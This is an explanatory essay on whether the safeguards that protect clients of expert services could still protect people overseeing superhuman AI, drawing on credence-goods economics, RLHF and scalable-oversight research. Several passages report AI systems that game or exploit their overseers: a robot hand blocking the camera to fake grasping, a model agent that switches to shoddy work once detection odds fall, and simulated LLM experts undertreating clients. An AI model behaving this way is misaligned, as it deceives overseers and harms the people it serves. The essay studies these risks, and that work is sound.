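# Whether the ways people supervise experts would still work on superhuman AI

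## What protects people who cannot judge an expert's work, and what would it mean for that protection to scale?

People often hire experts whose work they cannot judge. A patient whose surgeon recommends removing the gallbladder has little means of knowing whether the operation is necessary, and may not know afterwards either, since the pain might have stopped anyway. Economists call such a service a credence good, meaning that the buyer often cannot tell, even afterwards, whether it was what they needed. Patients still get fair treatment much of the time, partly because of the surgeon's conscience and partly because of arrangements such as malpractice law, hospital inspection and second opinions, all of which were developed for human experts. AI systems now do a growing share of expert work, and it is unclear which of these arrangements would still protect anyone if the expert were an AI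 far more capable than any person.

The patient is the principal, who delegates a task, and the surgeon is the agent, who carries it out. Whoever checks the surgeon's work is an overseer. This can be the patient, but is more often a hospital committee, a court or a regulator. When the agent is an AI, the overseer could be another AI system. The expertise gap is the difference in knowledge or ability between the agent and the principal.

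The gap seems to affect who gets surgery. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, cite research from 1993 in which people with a doctor in the family were substantially less likely to have an operation. Doctors' relatives may also differ from other patients in their health or their willingness to have surgery, so this evidence is only suggestive. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer divide the ways an expert can fail a client into three, which they illustrate with a leaking car cooler. A mechanic undertreats the car by replacing only the gasket when the cooler itself is broken, overtreats it by replacing the whole cooler when a new gasket would have been enough, and overcharges by fitting a gasket and billing for a cooler.

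### The remedies

A remedy is any arrangement that protects a principal who cannot fully judge the agent's work. Verifiability means that the buyer can see and prove which service the expert delivered. A scar and a hospital record show a patient that an operation took place, but not that it was needed. Liability makes the surgeon answerable when the treatment fails to solve the problem. In economists' basic model, liability rules out undertreatment, but Balafoutas and Kerschbamer note that it does not directly prevent overtreatment or overcharging. Outcome review means judging the surgeon by results, for instance by comparing death rates over several hundred operations, so nobody has to follow what happened in the operating theatre.

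A competent inspector can examine the work itself, usually a sample of it. A patient can get a second opinion from another expert who also examines them and, ideally, earns nothing from the operation. Regulators license surgeons, set rules for them and can stop them practising, so that patients do not each have to investigate. Some checks require no understanding of the work. Someone who knows no surgery can discover that a sponge is missing by counting the sponges before and after an operation, and a simple program can confirm every step of a mathematical proof that no reader has followed.

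Several of these remedies bring in another person with the surgeon's expertise, without making the patient any better at judging the surgeon's work. Inspection, second opinions and much of regulation do this, as does a malpractice court when it calls an expert witness. When the expert being checked is human, such a person can nearly always be found, for a fee.

### What AI systems do in late 2026, and how people trained them

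AI already does a good deal of expert work that the people responsible for it no longer read closely. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (October 2026) note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Anthropic estimates that in August 2026 its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development and at least collaborated in more than 90%. "Led" means that the model completed most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervised, corrected its course and approved the result. Bodkin and colleagues observe that a person can do all of that without understanding the work.

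Members of the public are in a similar position when they ask a chatbot about a rash or a contract. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), an experimental study of markets for expert services, treats the language model in such cases as an expert whose skill the consumer cannot adequately judge.

Some of the people who trained these systems were in the patient's position. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model towards answers that human raters prefer. An early demonstration, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. A person watched two short clips of the robot and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. A program then worked out a scoring rule to fit the person's choices, and the robot practised until it scored well. During practice, the program sent the person more clips to compare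 whenever it was most uncertain. The robot learned the backflip from about 900 choices, which took the person less than an hour, and about 70 hours of simulated practice.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out what became the standard recipe for language models. They hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

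1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them, on about 13,000 prompts.
2. For another 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score *r*. The scores have a definite meaning: the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so a lead of one point corresponds to about 73%.
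3. The language model answered 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from where step 1 had left it. No human judged anything in this step.

Raters preferred the resulting model's answers to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another in about 73% of comparisons, so the standard the model was learning was itself somewhat inconsistent.

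These protections depend on work being easier to judge than to do. Nearly everyone can recognise a backflip, for example, though hardly anyone can do one. But a rater comparing two answers they could not have written is like a client comparing two experts, and can reward only what looks right. OpenAI met this problem in 2017, when a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping it. Like clients who don't know they have been undertreated, the raters approved work that had not been done. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the picture that made depth visible, which they could do because they knew what grasping was. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* (2024) describes trainers struggling to spot ChatGPT's increasingly subtle inaccuracies, and calls this a fundamental limitation of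 RLHF as models come to know more than anyone who could give feedback. Hiring better raters helps only while better raters exist. According to *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), automatic scoring already outperforms non-expert raters in many cases, and people qualified to judge long texts are notoriously hard to recruit.

A rater is in a worse position than a patient in one respect, because the rater's mistaken approval goes into the training data and the model learns to repeat whatever earned it. A patient's mistaken gratitude has little effect on how a surgeon operates, because the surgeon learned from other surgeons.

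RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Nathan Lambert's *RLHF Book* describes it alongside training on verifiable rewards, a newer method for tasks whose answers a program can check. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes developers training many specialist models, in mathematics or programming for example, and then training one general model to match them. Automatic checks have replaced human raters for some of the work the raters were least able to judge, but no such check exists for advice, strategy or most long-form writing.

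### Three gaps, and the overseer's own competence

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let weaker overseers reliably supervise stronger AI systems. Bodkin and colleagues give two standard definitions, one concerned with overseers' limited time and the other with their limited ability. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues defined the problem as making effective use of limited human oversight. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists some candidate methods, such as giving the weaker overseer more computing power or having two capable systems debate in front of it, but cautions that these might not scale to superhuman systems. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a leading laboratory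 uses such a protocol in production.

The expertise gap can be divided further into gaps in knowledge and gaps in ability. An agent may know more, as when a surgeon has seen a scan that the patient has not, and an honest explanation narrows this kind of gap. An agent may also be able to do more. A club chess player can see every piece and know every rule but still not understand why a grandmaster's move is good, and more facts would not help much.

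Speed and volume can defeat even an overseer who is as capable as the agent. A surgeon could review one colleague's operations but not those of ten thousand colleagues working through the night. Bodkin and colleagues expect speed and volume to be the first things to overwhelm human oversight of AI research, long before the output becomes too hard for an expert to understand. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) finds that the mismatch in speed and volume already strains legal accountability where one person oversees a single AI agent, and that it is most acute where tasks are easy to perform and hard to verify.

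*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. Faster agents increase the need for oversight because they produce more code and more decisions to review. But automation can also shrink the gap, because AI systems leave extensive logs, people can monitor them continuously in a way that human staff would not tolerate, and a more capable system may make fewer errors. A company that is able to oversee its AI systems may still not do so if it decides that review costs too much.

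Whether an overseer is good enough for the job also differs from how far ahead the agent is. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) separates the two with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Only the difference in skill at the game matters. An overseer rated *d* points below the agent wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)), which is 50% for equals and about 9% at a gap of 400 points. However, skill at a particular game rises with general ability only between a floor and a ceiling. Below the floor a player is hopeless, as a toddler is at chess, and above the ceiling further ability doesn't help, as in noughts and crosses.

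Engels and colleagues tested the idea on a game in which two players take turns to raise a count by one to four, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who lands on 16 can always win, because the opponent must then stop between 17 and 20, within reach of 21. The same holds for 11 and 6. Language models wrote programs to play the game. As predicted, performance was flat among the weakest models, improved with more capable ones, and levelled off once the models had found the winning strategy. An overseer who has reached the ceiling is safe however intelligent the opponent is, while one below the floor gains nothing from a modest improvement and loses nothing more when the agent improves.

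Most patients know too little to judge a surgeon's work, so a more brilliant surgeon does not make them any more helpless. They rely on other people who know enough to judge it. But a superhuman agent might do tasks that no human knows enough to judge. How much an overseer needs to know depends on what the overseer has to do. In the experiments of *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), weak models improved stronger ones by criticising their answers, without having to solve the task or judge the whole answer. This works as long as the criticism is not misleading.

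### Gradual decline and abrupt failure

Describing how protection declines requires a way to measure it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which came out of a seminar on human oversight, counts oversight as effective when it reduces the occurrence and severity of harm, including harm caused by the overseer's own interventions. Protection can then be measured as the share of harm that a remedy prevents. As the expertise gap grows, protection declines gradually if every small widening of the gap reduces that share only slightly. It fails abruptly if the share holds up to some point and then mostly disappears within a narrow range. Nuclear engineers plan for the same kind of abrupt change in reactors. In the International Atomic Energy Agency's 2022 glossary, a "cliff edge effect" involves an abrupt transition from one state of a facility to another after a small deviation in a parameter.

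For AI, "small" should probably be measured by the step from one model to its successor, because nobody can observe what lies between them. Even if a curve looks smooth on paper, the change is abrupt in practice when a single release covers most of it.

The chance of catching bad work can fall gradually as the expert's advantage over the checker grows. Under the Elo formula, it is 50% when the two are equal, 24% when the expert is rated 200 points higher, 9% at 400 points and 1% at 800. It can also drop all at once when detection depends on a single cue. Once the robot hand could block the camera's view, every check that relied on that camera was worthless.

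An agent's behaviour can change abruptly even while the chance of detection declines smoothly. Suppose that an agent gains 1 from shoddy work that passes, loses 10 from shoddy work that the overseer catches, and acts only to maximise its expected gain. It will do shoddy work once the chance of detection falls below one in eleven, which the Elo formula puts at a gap of 400 points between agent and overseer. As the gap grows from 399 to 401 points, the chance of detection falls by only about a tenth of a percentage point, but the agent goes from always honest to never honest. Among surgeons the change would be more gradual, because they differ in temperament and conscience and would not all switch at the same point, whereas thousands of copies of one model might. An agent that is honest for its own reasons has no such switching point, so the risk of an abrupt change depends largely on which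 kind of agent training produces.

The overseer's ability to notice that oversight has failed can decline or collapse separately from both. A reviewer who used to find ten faults a month and now finds two may be reviewing better work or may no longer understand it, and nobody can tell which from the count alone. Bodkin and colleagues cite a proposal by Lin and colleagues that there is a threshold of comprehension below which people go on approving work but their approvals mean nothing. Nobody has shown where such a threshold lies.

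Chan and colleagues suggest two ways for an organisation to find out whether oversight still works. It can trace defects back afterwards and compare how often they got through under different levels of review, which is informative, but only after the defects have got through. It can also instruct an AI system to sabotage work in a sealed-off copy of the research environment and count how many attempts the overseers catch. If the catch rate falls from nine in ten to seven in ten over successive tests, the organisation is warned while it still has time to act. However, the count covers only the kinds of sabotage that the test produces, and an agent far more capable than its testers might have others.

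## When can a client who cannot judge the work still get honest service?

A client can learn something about an expert's motives without understanding the expert's work. A mechanic who makes £20 profit on a new gasket and £300 on a new cooler has a reason to recommend the cooler, and a driver who knows both figures can be suspicious without knowing anything about engines. If the mechanic made the same profit on either job, that reason would disappear. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) built the now-standard model of credence goods around this idea and worked out when prices can keep an expert honest.

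### The model

A client has either a minor problem or a major one and cannot tell which, but knows that the chance of a major one is *h*. The expert diagnoses the problem, then gives either a cheap treatment, which costs the expert *c* and fixes only the minor problem, or an expensive one, which costs *C* and fixes either. The expert posts the prices before the diagnosis, *p* for the cheap treatment and *P* for the expensive one. A solved problem is worth *v* to the client and an unsolved one is worth nothing.

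| | Client has the minor problem | Client has the major problem |
|---|---|---|
| Expert gives the cheap treatment | *v* (correct) | 0 (undertreatment) |
| Expert gives the expensive treatment | *v* (overtreatment) | *v* (correct) |

The client is satisfied in three of the four cases, since a car runs again with a new engine even if it needed only a litre of oil. The client notices only undertreatment, because the car still won't start.

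Dulleck and Kerschbamer add four assumptions. Homogeneity means all clients have the same *h* and the same *v*. Commitment means a client who gets a diagnosis also gets the treatment from the same expert. The other two are verifiability, which here rules out overcharging completely, and liability, which rules out undertreatment. If homogeneity and commitment hold, along with either verifiability or liability, experts treat every client correctly and the market loses nothing to fraud. So the expert's superior knowledge alone does not explain cheating.

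The model also assumes that clients know what each treatment costs the expert, know the odds of a major problem, and can tell when their problem remains unsolved.

### Equal markups and flat fees

Suppose only verifiability holds. The expert has to charge for the treatment actually given, so the profit on a client is the markup, *p* − *c* on the cheap treatment or *P* − *C* on the expensive one. If the expensive treatment has the larger markup, the expert gives it to everybody. If the cheap treatment has the larger markup, everybody gets that, including the people it cannot help. If the markups are equal, the expert earns the same from either treatment and has no financial reason to ignore the diagnosis.

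Clients can follow this reasoning too, so they will pay less to an expert whose prices invite cheating. Experts who want their business therefore post equal markups. Even an expert without rivals has reason to do this. Such an expert can charge clients nearly everything the service is worth to them, and so profits most when its value exceeds its cost by as much as possible. If *v* = 10, *c* = 2, *C* = 6 and the odds are even, honest treatment creates 6 more in value than it costs, compared with 4 for giving everybody the expensive treatment and 3 for giving everybody the cheap one.

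The weakness of this arrangement is that the expert is honest only when the two prices stand in one exact relation. With the same numbers, if the cheap treatment is priced at 3, the expensive one must be priced at exactly 7. The client's expected gain is then 5. At 6.99 the expert gives everybody the cheap treatment, and the expected gain falls to 2. At 7.01 the expert gives everybody the expensive treatment, and the client gains 2.99.

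Even at 7, the expert has no more reason to be honest than to cheat. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that such an expert gives the right treatment, and note that slight guilt would have the same effect. Without this assumption, their model also allows outcomes in which experts with equal markups deliberately give clients the wrong treatment. Dulleck and Kerschbamer dismiss these outcomes as implausible, which seems reasonable for mechanics.

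Now suppose that liability holds but verifiability does not, so the client cannot see which treatment the expert gave. The expert must solve the problem and does so as cheaply as possible, because an unnecessary engine would only add to the expert's own costs. But the expert can claim to have done the expensive job every time. Clients foresee this and consider only the higher of the two prices, so the expert in effect charges a flat fee. Competition pushes that fee down to the average cost of treatment, *c* + *h*(*C* − *c*). Everyone gets the treatment they need, though clients with minor problems pay for work that the expert didn't do.

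If both protections hold, only overtreatment remains possible, and the expert gains nothing from it if the markup on the expensive treatment is no larger than the markup on the cheap one. A range of prices meets this condition, so small pricing mistakes do no harm. Dulleck and Kerschbamer see rough versions of these schemes in real markets. Garages that set a standard time for each job and charge one hourly rate come close to equal markups, and American health maintenance organisations, which treat members for a fixed fee, come close to the flat price.

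Honest service depends less on homogeneity and commitment. Clients are never strictly homogeneous, as Dulleck and Kerschbamer concede. When clients differ, an expert who has no rivals may sell careful diagnosis to those who probably have the minor problem, and steer the others into the expensive treatment at a bargain price without a serious diagnosis. Competition removes the incentive to do this. Commitment matters when liability is the only protection. Without commitment, a rival can lure away the clients who are overpaying for minor jobs, and some people end up paying for a second diagnosis.

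Proposition 4 in the same work covers the case in which verifiability and liability both fail. The expert gives every client the cheap treatment and charges for the expensive one. Clients foresee this and know their chance of a cure is only 1 − *h*, so they will pay at most (1 − *h*)*v* − *d*, where *v* is the value of a cure and *d* is the cost of getting a diagnosis. The market survives only if this covers the cost *c* of the cheap treatment, that is, if *v* ≥ (*c* + *d*)/(1 − *h*). Even then, nobody with a major problem is cured. If *v* is lower, trade stops. This all assumes that clients can at least tell that the expert did something. If they cannot, the expert does nothing, and the market closes however much a cure is worth.

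### A worked market

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) work out what the theory predicts for this market, using the numbers that laboratory researchers have used since 2011. Four experts compete for four clients. A solved problem is worth 10 to the client, and problems are equally likely to be minor or major. The minor treatment costs the expert 2 and the major treatment costs 6. Diagnosis is free, and prices are whole numbers. A client who doesn't enter the market gets 1.6, and an expert without clients gets nothing.

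With neither protection, every client gets the cheap treatment at the higher price. The treatment works half the time, so it is worth 5 on average. Clients can get 1.6 by staying at home, so they will pay at most 3.4. The experts undercut one another until the price reaches 3, the lowest at which they make any profit. Each client then earns 2 on average and the expert earns 1 per client, for a total of 12 across the whole market.

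With verifiability, the experts post prices of 3 and 7, a markup of 1 on each treatment. Clients pay 5 on average and always get a cure, so each client earns 5 and the expert again earns 1. Total earnings across the four clients and their experts are 24. With liability, experts charge a flat price of 5 against an average cost of 4, so earnings are the same. Without protection, the total is 12 lower because, on average, two of the four clients have a major problem that nobody solves. Each of them forgoes a cure worth 10 and the expert saves 4 by not providing it, a net loss of 6 per client.

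A small extension of the example illustrates how suddenly an unprotected market can fail. If the price stays at 3 but the probability of a major problem rises from 0.50 to 0.55, the cheap treatment is worth 4.5 to a client on average. After paying 3, the client keeps 1.5, which is less than the 1.6 from staying out of the market, so all four clients leave and the total drops to 6.4. With either protection, the same change lowers the total only from 24 to 23.2.

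The collapse is sudden partly because prices must be whole numbers. Clients would stay if experts could charge 2.90, and if prices could fall all the way to cost, trade would continue until the odds reached 0.64. By then there would be no gains from trade left, so nobody would lose anything when the market closed. Trade would still stop at a definite point, but income would fall gradually until then. The market can collapse with a real loss only if something prevents prices from adjusting.

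### How people behaved in the experiment

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) tested the theory on 936 students, who played this market for money. Each student was placed in a group of eight and remained a seller or a client for all 16 rounds. The software enforced the protections perfectly. Under liability, sellers could not choose an insufficient treatment, and under verifiability, the treatment automatically determined the price. The experiment also varied whether clients could choose among four sellers (competition) or met one at random, and whether they could recognise sellers who had treated them before (reputation). Combining the two protections with these two market features gave 16 conditions.

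In the baseline, with neither competition nor reputation, sellers also had an outside option of 1.6. In theory, there would be no trade without protection and perfect efficiency with either protection. Efficiency here means the market's actual gain over everyone's outside options, as a share of the possible gain.

| Protection | Clients who traded | Efficiency | Major problems undertreated | Client's average earnings | Efficiency with competition |
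|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 18% | 53% | 1.00 | 13% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% | 1.06 | 34% |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | impossible | 2.12 | 92% |
| Both | 82% | 81% | impossible | 2.37 | 88% |

Liability had roughly the effect that theory predicted. Verifiability had almost no effect in the baseline and only a moderate one under competition. Reputation raised trade from 45% to 63% in the unprotected baseline market, but sellers undertreated just as often, so clients had become more trusting without getting better service. Clients could draw only on their own experience, so public ratings might have worked better.

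Verifiability seems to have failed because it depends on equal markups, and only about 4% of the price pairs sellers posted had them. The most common pair was 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. These prices look fair, since an honest seller and the client would each have earned 3 on average, but they give the seller an incentive to undertreat, because the seller makes 4 on the cheap treatment and only 2 on the expensive one.

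Equal markups also failed to guarantee honesty when sellers did post them. Under those prices, clients who needed only the cheap treatment got the expensive one 40% of the time. Dulleck and colleagues think that many sellers cared about how their earnings compared with the client's, which is consistent with the payoffs. With prices of 4 and 8, a seller earns 2 either way. The client earns 6 after the honest cheap treatment but only 2, the same as the seller, after needless expensive treatment. A seller motivated by spite or a sense of fairness can therefore overtreat the client without losing money. When an expert earns the same either way, other motives decide which treatment the client gets, and those motives may work against the client.

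Other motives also helped clients. With no protection, 27% of the sellers gave the right treatment in every round, although cheating would have earned them more. That is why the unprotected market did better than the theory predicted. Clients still did badly, earning 1.00 a round when they could have had 1.6 by refusing to trade, and they were slow to learn this. Even after an undertreatment, they traded again in the next round 32% of the time, compared with 57% after a satisfactory treatment.

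The experiment is strong evidence that liability works when nobody can evade it. It is weak evidence about how often liability can be enforced, which is a matter for malpractice law. Dulleck and colleagues point out that strict liability requires proof of the outcome, which is often unavailable in medicine, for example when a patient has to prove pain. Verifiability did poorly even though the software enforced it perfectly too, so that result is harder to dismiss.

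### Language models in the same market

Two sets of experiments have since put language models into this market. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Alexander Erlei gave all eight roles to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and simulated 40 one-round markets for each condition. Some experts had no stated aim, while others were told to maximise their own earnings, to care only about fairness between themselves and the client, or to maximise the two parties' combined earnings. No client approached an expert when the market had no protection or when it had verifiability, but every client did when it had liability.

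Erlei also recruited people online, about 300 as experts and 305 as clients, to play single rounds for money. About 30% of these experts meant to cheat at least one client. Other clients faced Claude, which was instructed to maximise its owner's earnings. Without protection, 66% of clients approached a human expert, while between 44% and 50% approached Claude. With liability, 77% or 78% approached either kind. However, liability did not limit prices, and a group of four clients earned about 10 in total with human experts but less than 8 with two of the three versions of Claude.

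One of those versions tests the equal-markup theory unusually directly. Erlei showed Claude 300 records of earlier choices by human clients, and under verifiability Claude then posted prices of 4 and 8, a markup of 2 on each treatment. As the theory predicts, clients were willing to approach it, and 67% did, about as many as approached human experts. Claude gave them all the cheap treatment, failing to act on the diagnosis even though it had nothing to gain from this. As a group the clients earned 4.8, less than the 6.4 they would have had by staying away. The assumption that an indifferent expert will be honest was plausible for mechanics but false for this system.

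Erlei and Meub repeated the simulations with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. They ran 600 one-round markets, then 15 markets of 16 rounds for each of the longer conditions. The simulated clients responded to low prices and ignored markups. In the one-round markets with verifiability, experts told to maximise their own earnings charged 5 and 9, which are equal markups, and no clients came. Experts with no stated aim charged about 4 and 7, which favours undertreatment, and every client came, although these experts were cheats too.

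Over 16 rounds, the experts lowered their prices and nearly all the clients entered the market, but the cheating continued. Without reputation, simulated experts with no stated aim undertreated practically every major problem, with or without verifiability. In comparable markets with competition, human experts undertreated 73% of major problems without verifiability and 53% with it. Verifiability raised efficiency from 13% to 34% among people but lowered it from 47% to 9% among the simulated agents. The comparison is rough because the human sellers had an outside option and the simulated ones did not.

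A single sentence in the instructions changed how the AI experts behaved. Those told to care only about fairness undertreated less than 2% of major problems in the unprotected market, and those told to maximise combined earnings undertreated about 6%. The second group charged too little and lost money, which no real business could do for long. Human sellers within the same market had varied widely in honesty, and their average behaviour changed only moderately between conditions. Copies of one model given the same instruction behaved nearly alike, so changing the instruction could take a market from almost universal cheating to almost none.

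If the instruction matters this much, clients would benefit from seeing it. Erlei also tested this, by letting human experts hand their decisions to Claude and choose its aim, which was either kept secret or made public. Without any other protection, 66% of clients approached an expert when the aim was secret and 80% did when it was public. The market's total income rose from 52% to 74% of the maximum (it would be 27% if nobody traded). The share of clients' choices going to experts with a self-interested model fell from 53% to 11%, and the share going to experts whose model maximised combined earnings rose from 20% to 58%.

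This is a promising remedy, and it would not require the client to understand the work. But the disclosure must be true, and in the experiment the researcher guaranteed that it was. It is easy to publish an instruction typed into a prompt, but nobody can yet do the same for the aims a system has acquired through training. A client of a far more capable system would have to take somebody's word for what those aims are.

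Neither set of simulations involved a widening gap in ability. In the AI-only markets, the client was a copy of the expert and lacked only the diagnosis. The models were also told to play a participant and find a strategy, which differs from how a company would set up a medical assistant. The simulations do show that an AI expert that alone knows the diagnosis may exploit that advantage, and that markups do not reliably prevent it.

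### What a wider gap removes first

In the model, the client can get honest service despite knowing nothing about the diagnosis. Making the expert more capable changes this result only if it keeps the client from knowing something else they need to know, which is different for each of the two protections.

Equal markups protect clients only if they know the expert's costs, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer call a very strong assumption. Suppose that in the worked market a better model lowers the cost of the expensive treatment from 6 to 5, and clients don't hear about it. Prices of 3 and 7 still look honest to them, but the markups are now 1 and 2, so the expert gives everybody the expensive treatment. The client's expected gain falls from 5 to 3. An honest rival who posts prices with truly equal markups, 3 and 6, appears to earn nothing on the expensive treatment, so clients expect the rival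 to undertreat and choose the dishonest expert instead. An expert who cares only about profit would overtreat even if clients were wrong about the cost by much less.

This assumption will probably be the first to fail with AI, and it may already have failed. Costs change with every new model and improvement in the software that runs it, and the developer learns of these changes long before customers do. Customers can see a metered price for the computing they use, but they do not know the developer's margin on it or how much computing their problem needed.

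Checking which treatment the expert gave also becomes harder as the knowledge gap grows. Dulleck and Kerschbamer observe that a driver who asks to see the old part has to be able to tell an oil filter from an air filter. Someone who asks an AI for a thorough security review can perhaps confirm that it ran for six hours, but may not be able to tell whether it spent that time on the review.

The financial incentive to undertreat might, however, shrink as AI systems become more capable. In the model, an expert has no reason to undertreat anyone if the cheap and expensive treatments cost the expert the same, and a very capable system might do careful work for hardly more than careless work. That would help with a seller who wants to save on computing. It would not help with a system that had acquired some other reason to do the work badly, and neither would equal markups, since prices affect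 only those who care about money.

Liability does not require this knowledge about costs. Under a flat fee, the client needs only to see the price and recognise whether the problem is still there, though a court must be able to recognise it too. How long they can do so depends more on the kind of task than on how clever the expert is. People who could never have written a program can still tell when it crashes, but they may not notice a hidden security hole, or a flaw in a contract that matters only in a bankruptcy ten years later. Dulleck and colleagues mention goods whose benefit buyers never observe, such as tuna caught without harming dolphins. Much of what people might ask of a superhuman adviser could turn out to be of this kind, because they would have no independent idea of what a good answer would have achieved.

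So clients will probably lose their knowledge of costs early and for every task, and lose the ability to recognise failure later, task by task. The early loss probably matters less than the theory suggests, because verifiability achieved little even among people who knew every cost exactly. Losing the ability to recognise failure would be much worse, because undertreatment was the only one of the four cases in which the client was dissatisfied. A client who cannot detect it would be satisfied in all four.

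There is only poor evidence for the theory that clients would still be safe from the worst because they would realise the expert had every reason to cheat and stop buying. Clients in the 2011 experiment kept trading at a loss even though they could see each failure. GPT-5.1's clients did the same in the unprotected market when the experts had orders to maximise their own earnings and the clients could recognise them. Over 16 rounds each group of four earned about 55, and would have had 102 by staying away. Experiencing an unsolved problem slowly made the students more cautious. Clients who could not recognise an unsolved problem could not learn from it, and would most likely keep buying.

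## Do experts exploit clients more when the clients know less?

In the standard model of credence goods, all clients know equally little. Real clients vary in how much they know, and an expert can often tell from a sentence or two. Economists have therefore sent people to taxi drivers, dentists and repair shops with the same problem but different stories, and compared how the experts treated them.

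### Strangers in a taxi

For *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2011), Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues sent three men to the same taxi stand in Athens, a minute or two apart, to ask for the same destination. The first gave only the address, in Greek. The second also spoke Greek but added that he did not know the city. The third said the same as the second, but in English. Each carried a hidden GPS logger that recorded the route, so the researchers could measure any detour and work out the correct fare. Taxi rides suit this experiment because drivers rarely misunderstand what passengers need, and passengers know whether they have arrived. A driver can still overtreat, by taking a detour, or overcharge, by inventing a surcharge or tampering with the meter. Drivers who lease their cab pay a fixed rent, so they keep any extra money they collect.

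Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report the results of the researchers' 348 rides. Drivers took passengers who said they didn't know the city on detours about twice as long as those for passengers who seemed local. They overcharged 6% of the passengers who seemed to know the tariff and 22% of those who seemed not to. Taxi tariffs are the same all over Greece, so a Greek from another town would probably know the tariff but not the route. The drivers seem to have taken this into account, cheating passengers mainly on what they appeared not to know.

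The sums were small. In the first 174 rides, half the total, the average trip was 12.9 km, about 1 km of it unnecessary. If strangers' detours were twice as long as the local's, the local's averaged roughly 0.6 km and each stranger's 1.2 km, a difference of about 40 cents at the daytime rate. In those first rides, drivers also seemed to cheat passengers in suits more than passengers with backpacks, but the effect disappeared in the full set of rides. Several of the other field studies have samples no larger than those first 174 rides.

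### Insurance, antibiotics and fillings

Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe audits in India in which people posing as customers gave life insurance agents different impressions of how much they understood. Those who seemed to understand more got better advice, but the advice was generally very poor. Agents tended to recommend whatever paid them a higher commission, and as few as 5% of recommendations were suitable.

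A survey of German households by Bucher-Koenen and Koenen, which Balafoutas and Kerschbamer also summarise, suggests the same. Women and people without a degree, whom advisers may take to be less financially literate, received worse financial advice. Bucher-Koenen and Koenen's explanation is that clients who can find a decent investment alone will reject a poor recommendation, so the adviser has to offer them something better. Because this was not an experiment, the groups may have differed in other ways that affected the advice.

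The clearest result in medicine comes from audits in China, summarised in *Health Services as Credence Goods* (Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel, 2017). Students went to hospital doctors with identical flu-like complaints. The doctors, who received kickbacks on drugs bought at the hospital pharmacy, prescribed antibiotics to only 39% of the students who mentioned knowing about the inappropriate use of antibiotics, compared with 64% of the others.

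Gottschalk and colleagues tested a similar signal in Switzerland by sending one man with the same X-ray to 180 randomly chosen dentists. He had early decay confined to the enamel, which should not be filled according to Swiss guidelines and four dentists who advised the researchers. Fifty of the 180 recommended fillings anyway. At some visits he mentioned that he had uploaded the X-ray to a website where dentists give diagnoses, and that he was curious to compare the answers. This did not significantly change the recommendations.

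The Chinese patients had an advantage because they knew a general rule that nearly settled their case. A patient can't use a general rule to work out what an X-ray of his own tooth shows. The Swiss patient had also said only that he would be getting information, and a dentist could reasonably doubt that he would be able to use it.

It is hard to say how much of the Swiss overtreatment was deliberate. The dentists who wanted to drill proposed anything from one filling to six, and named 13 different teeth between them, which looks at least partly like poor judgement. But the chance that a dentist would recommend fillings fell by more than a percentage point with each extra day of waiting time for an appointment, which suggests that dentists with free time recommended unnecessary fillings to get more work.

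### Doctors as patients

Doctors who become patients are among the best-informed clients. In the 1993 research on surgery, which was only suggestive, Swiss doctors reported having had seven major operations a third less often than other people. *Physicians Treating Physicians* (Johnson and Rehavi, 2016) studied first births instead. Every pregnant woman needs some treatment within a narrow period, and under ordinary American insurance the obstetrician usually earns a few hundred dollars more for a caesarean than for a vaginal delivery. Johnson and Rehavi identified mothers who were physicians by matching birth records to lists of licensed doctors in California and by stated occupation in Texas, then compared them with other mothers from educated families.

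The physicians were up to 10% less likely to have a caesarean. In California, their rate was 2.1 percentage points lower than the 29% rate among other mothers. The gap came entirely from operations that the obstetrician proposed after labour had begun, when a patient has no time to consult anyone else. Physicians' choice of hospital accounted for only about a quarter of the gap. The physicians and their babies also had fewer complications. For example, infections were 1.2 percentage points less common among the physicians than among other mothers.

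Johnson and Rehavi then compared hospitals with opposite financial incentives. About 15% of Californian births took place in hospitals owned by a health maintenance organisation, where most doctors were salaried and every operation cost the hospital money. Mothers who were not physicians had a caesarean rate almost 5 percentage points lower there than elsewhere. Physician mothers had the same risk-adjusted rate in both kinds of hospital. The incentives apparently affected only the patients who lacked the medical knowledge to challenge their obstetricians.

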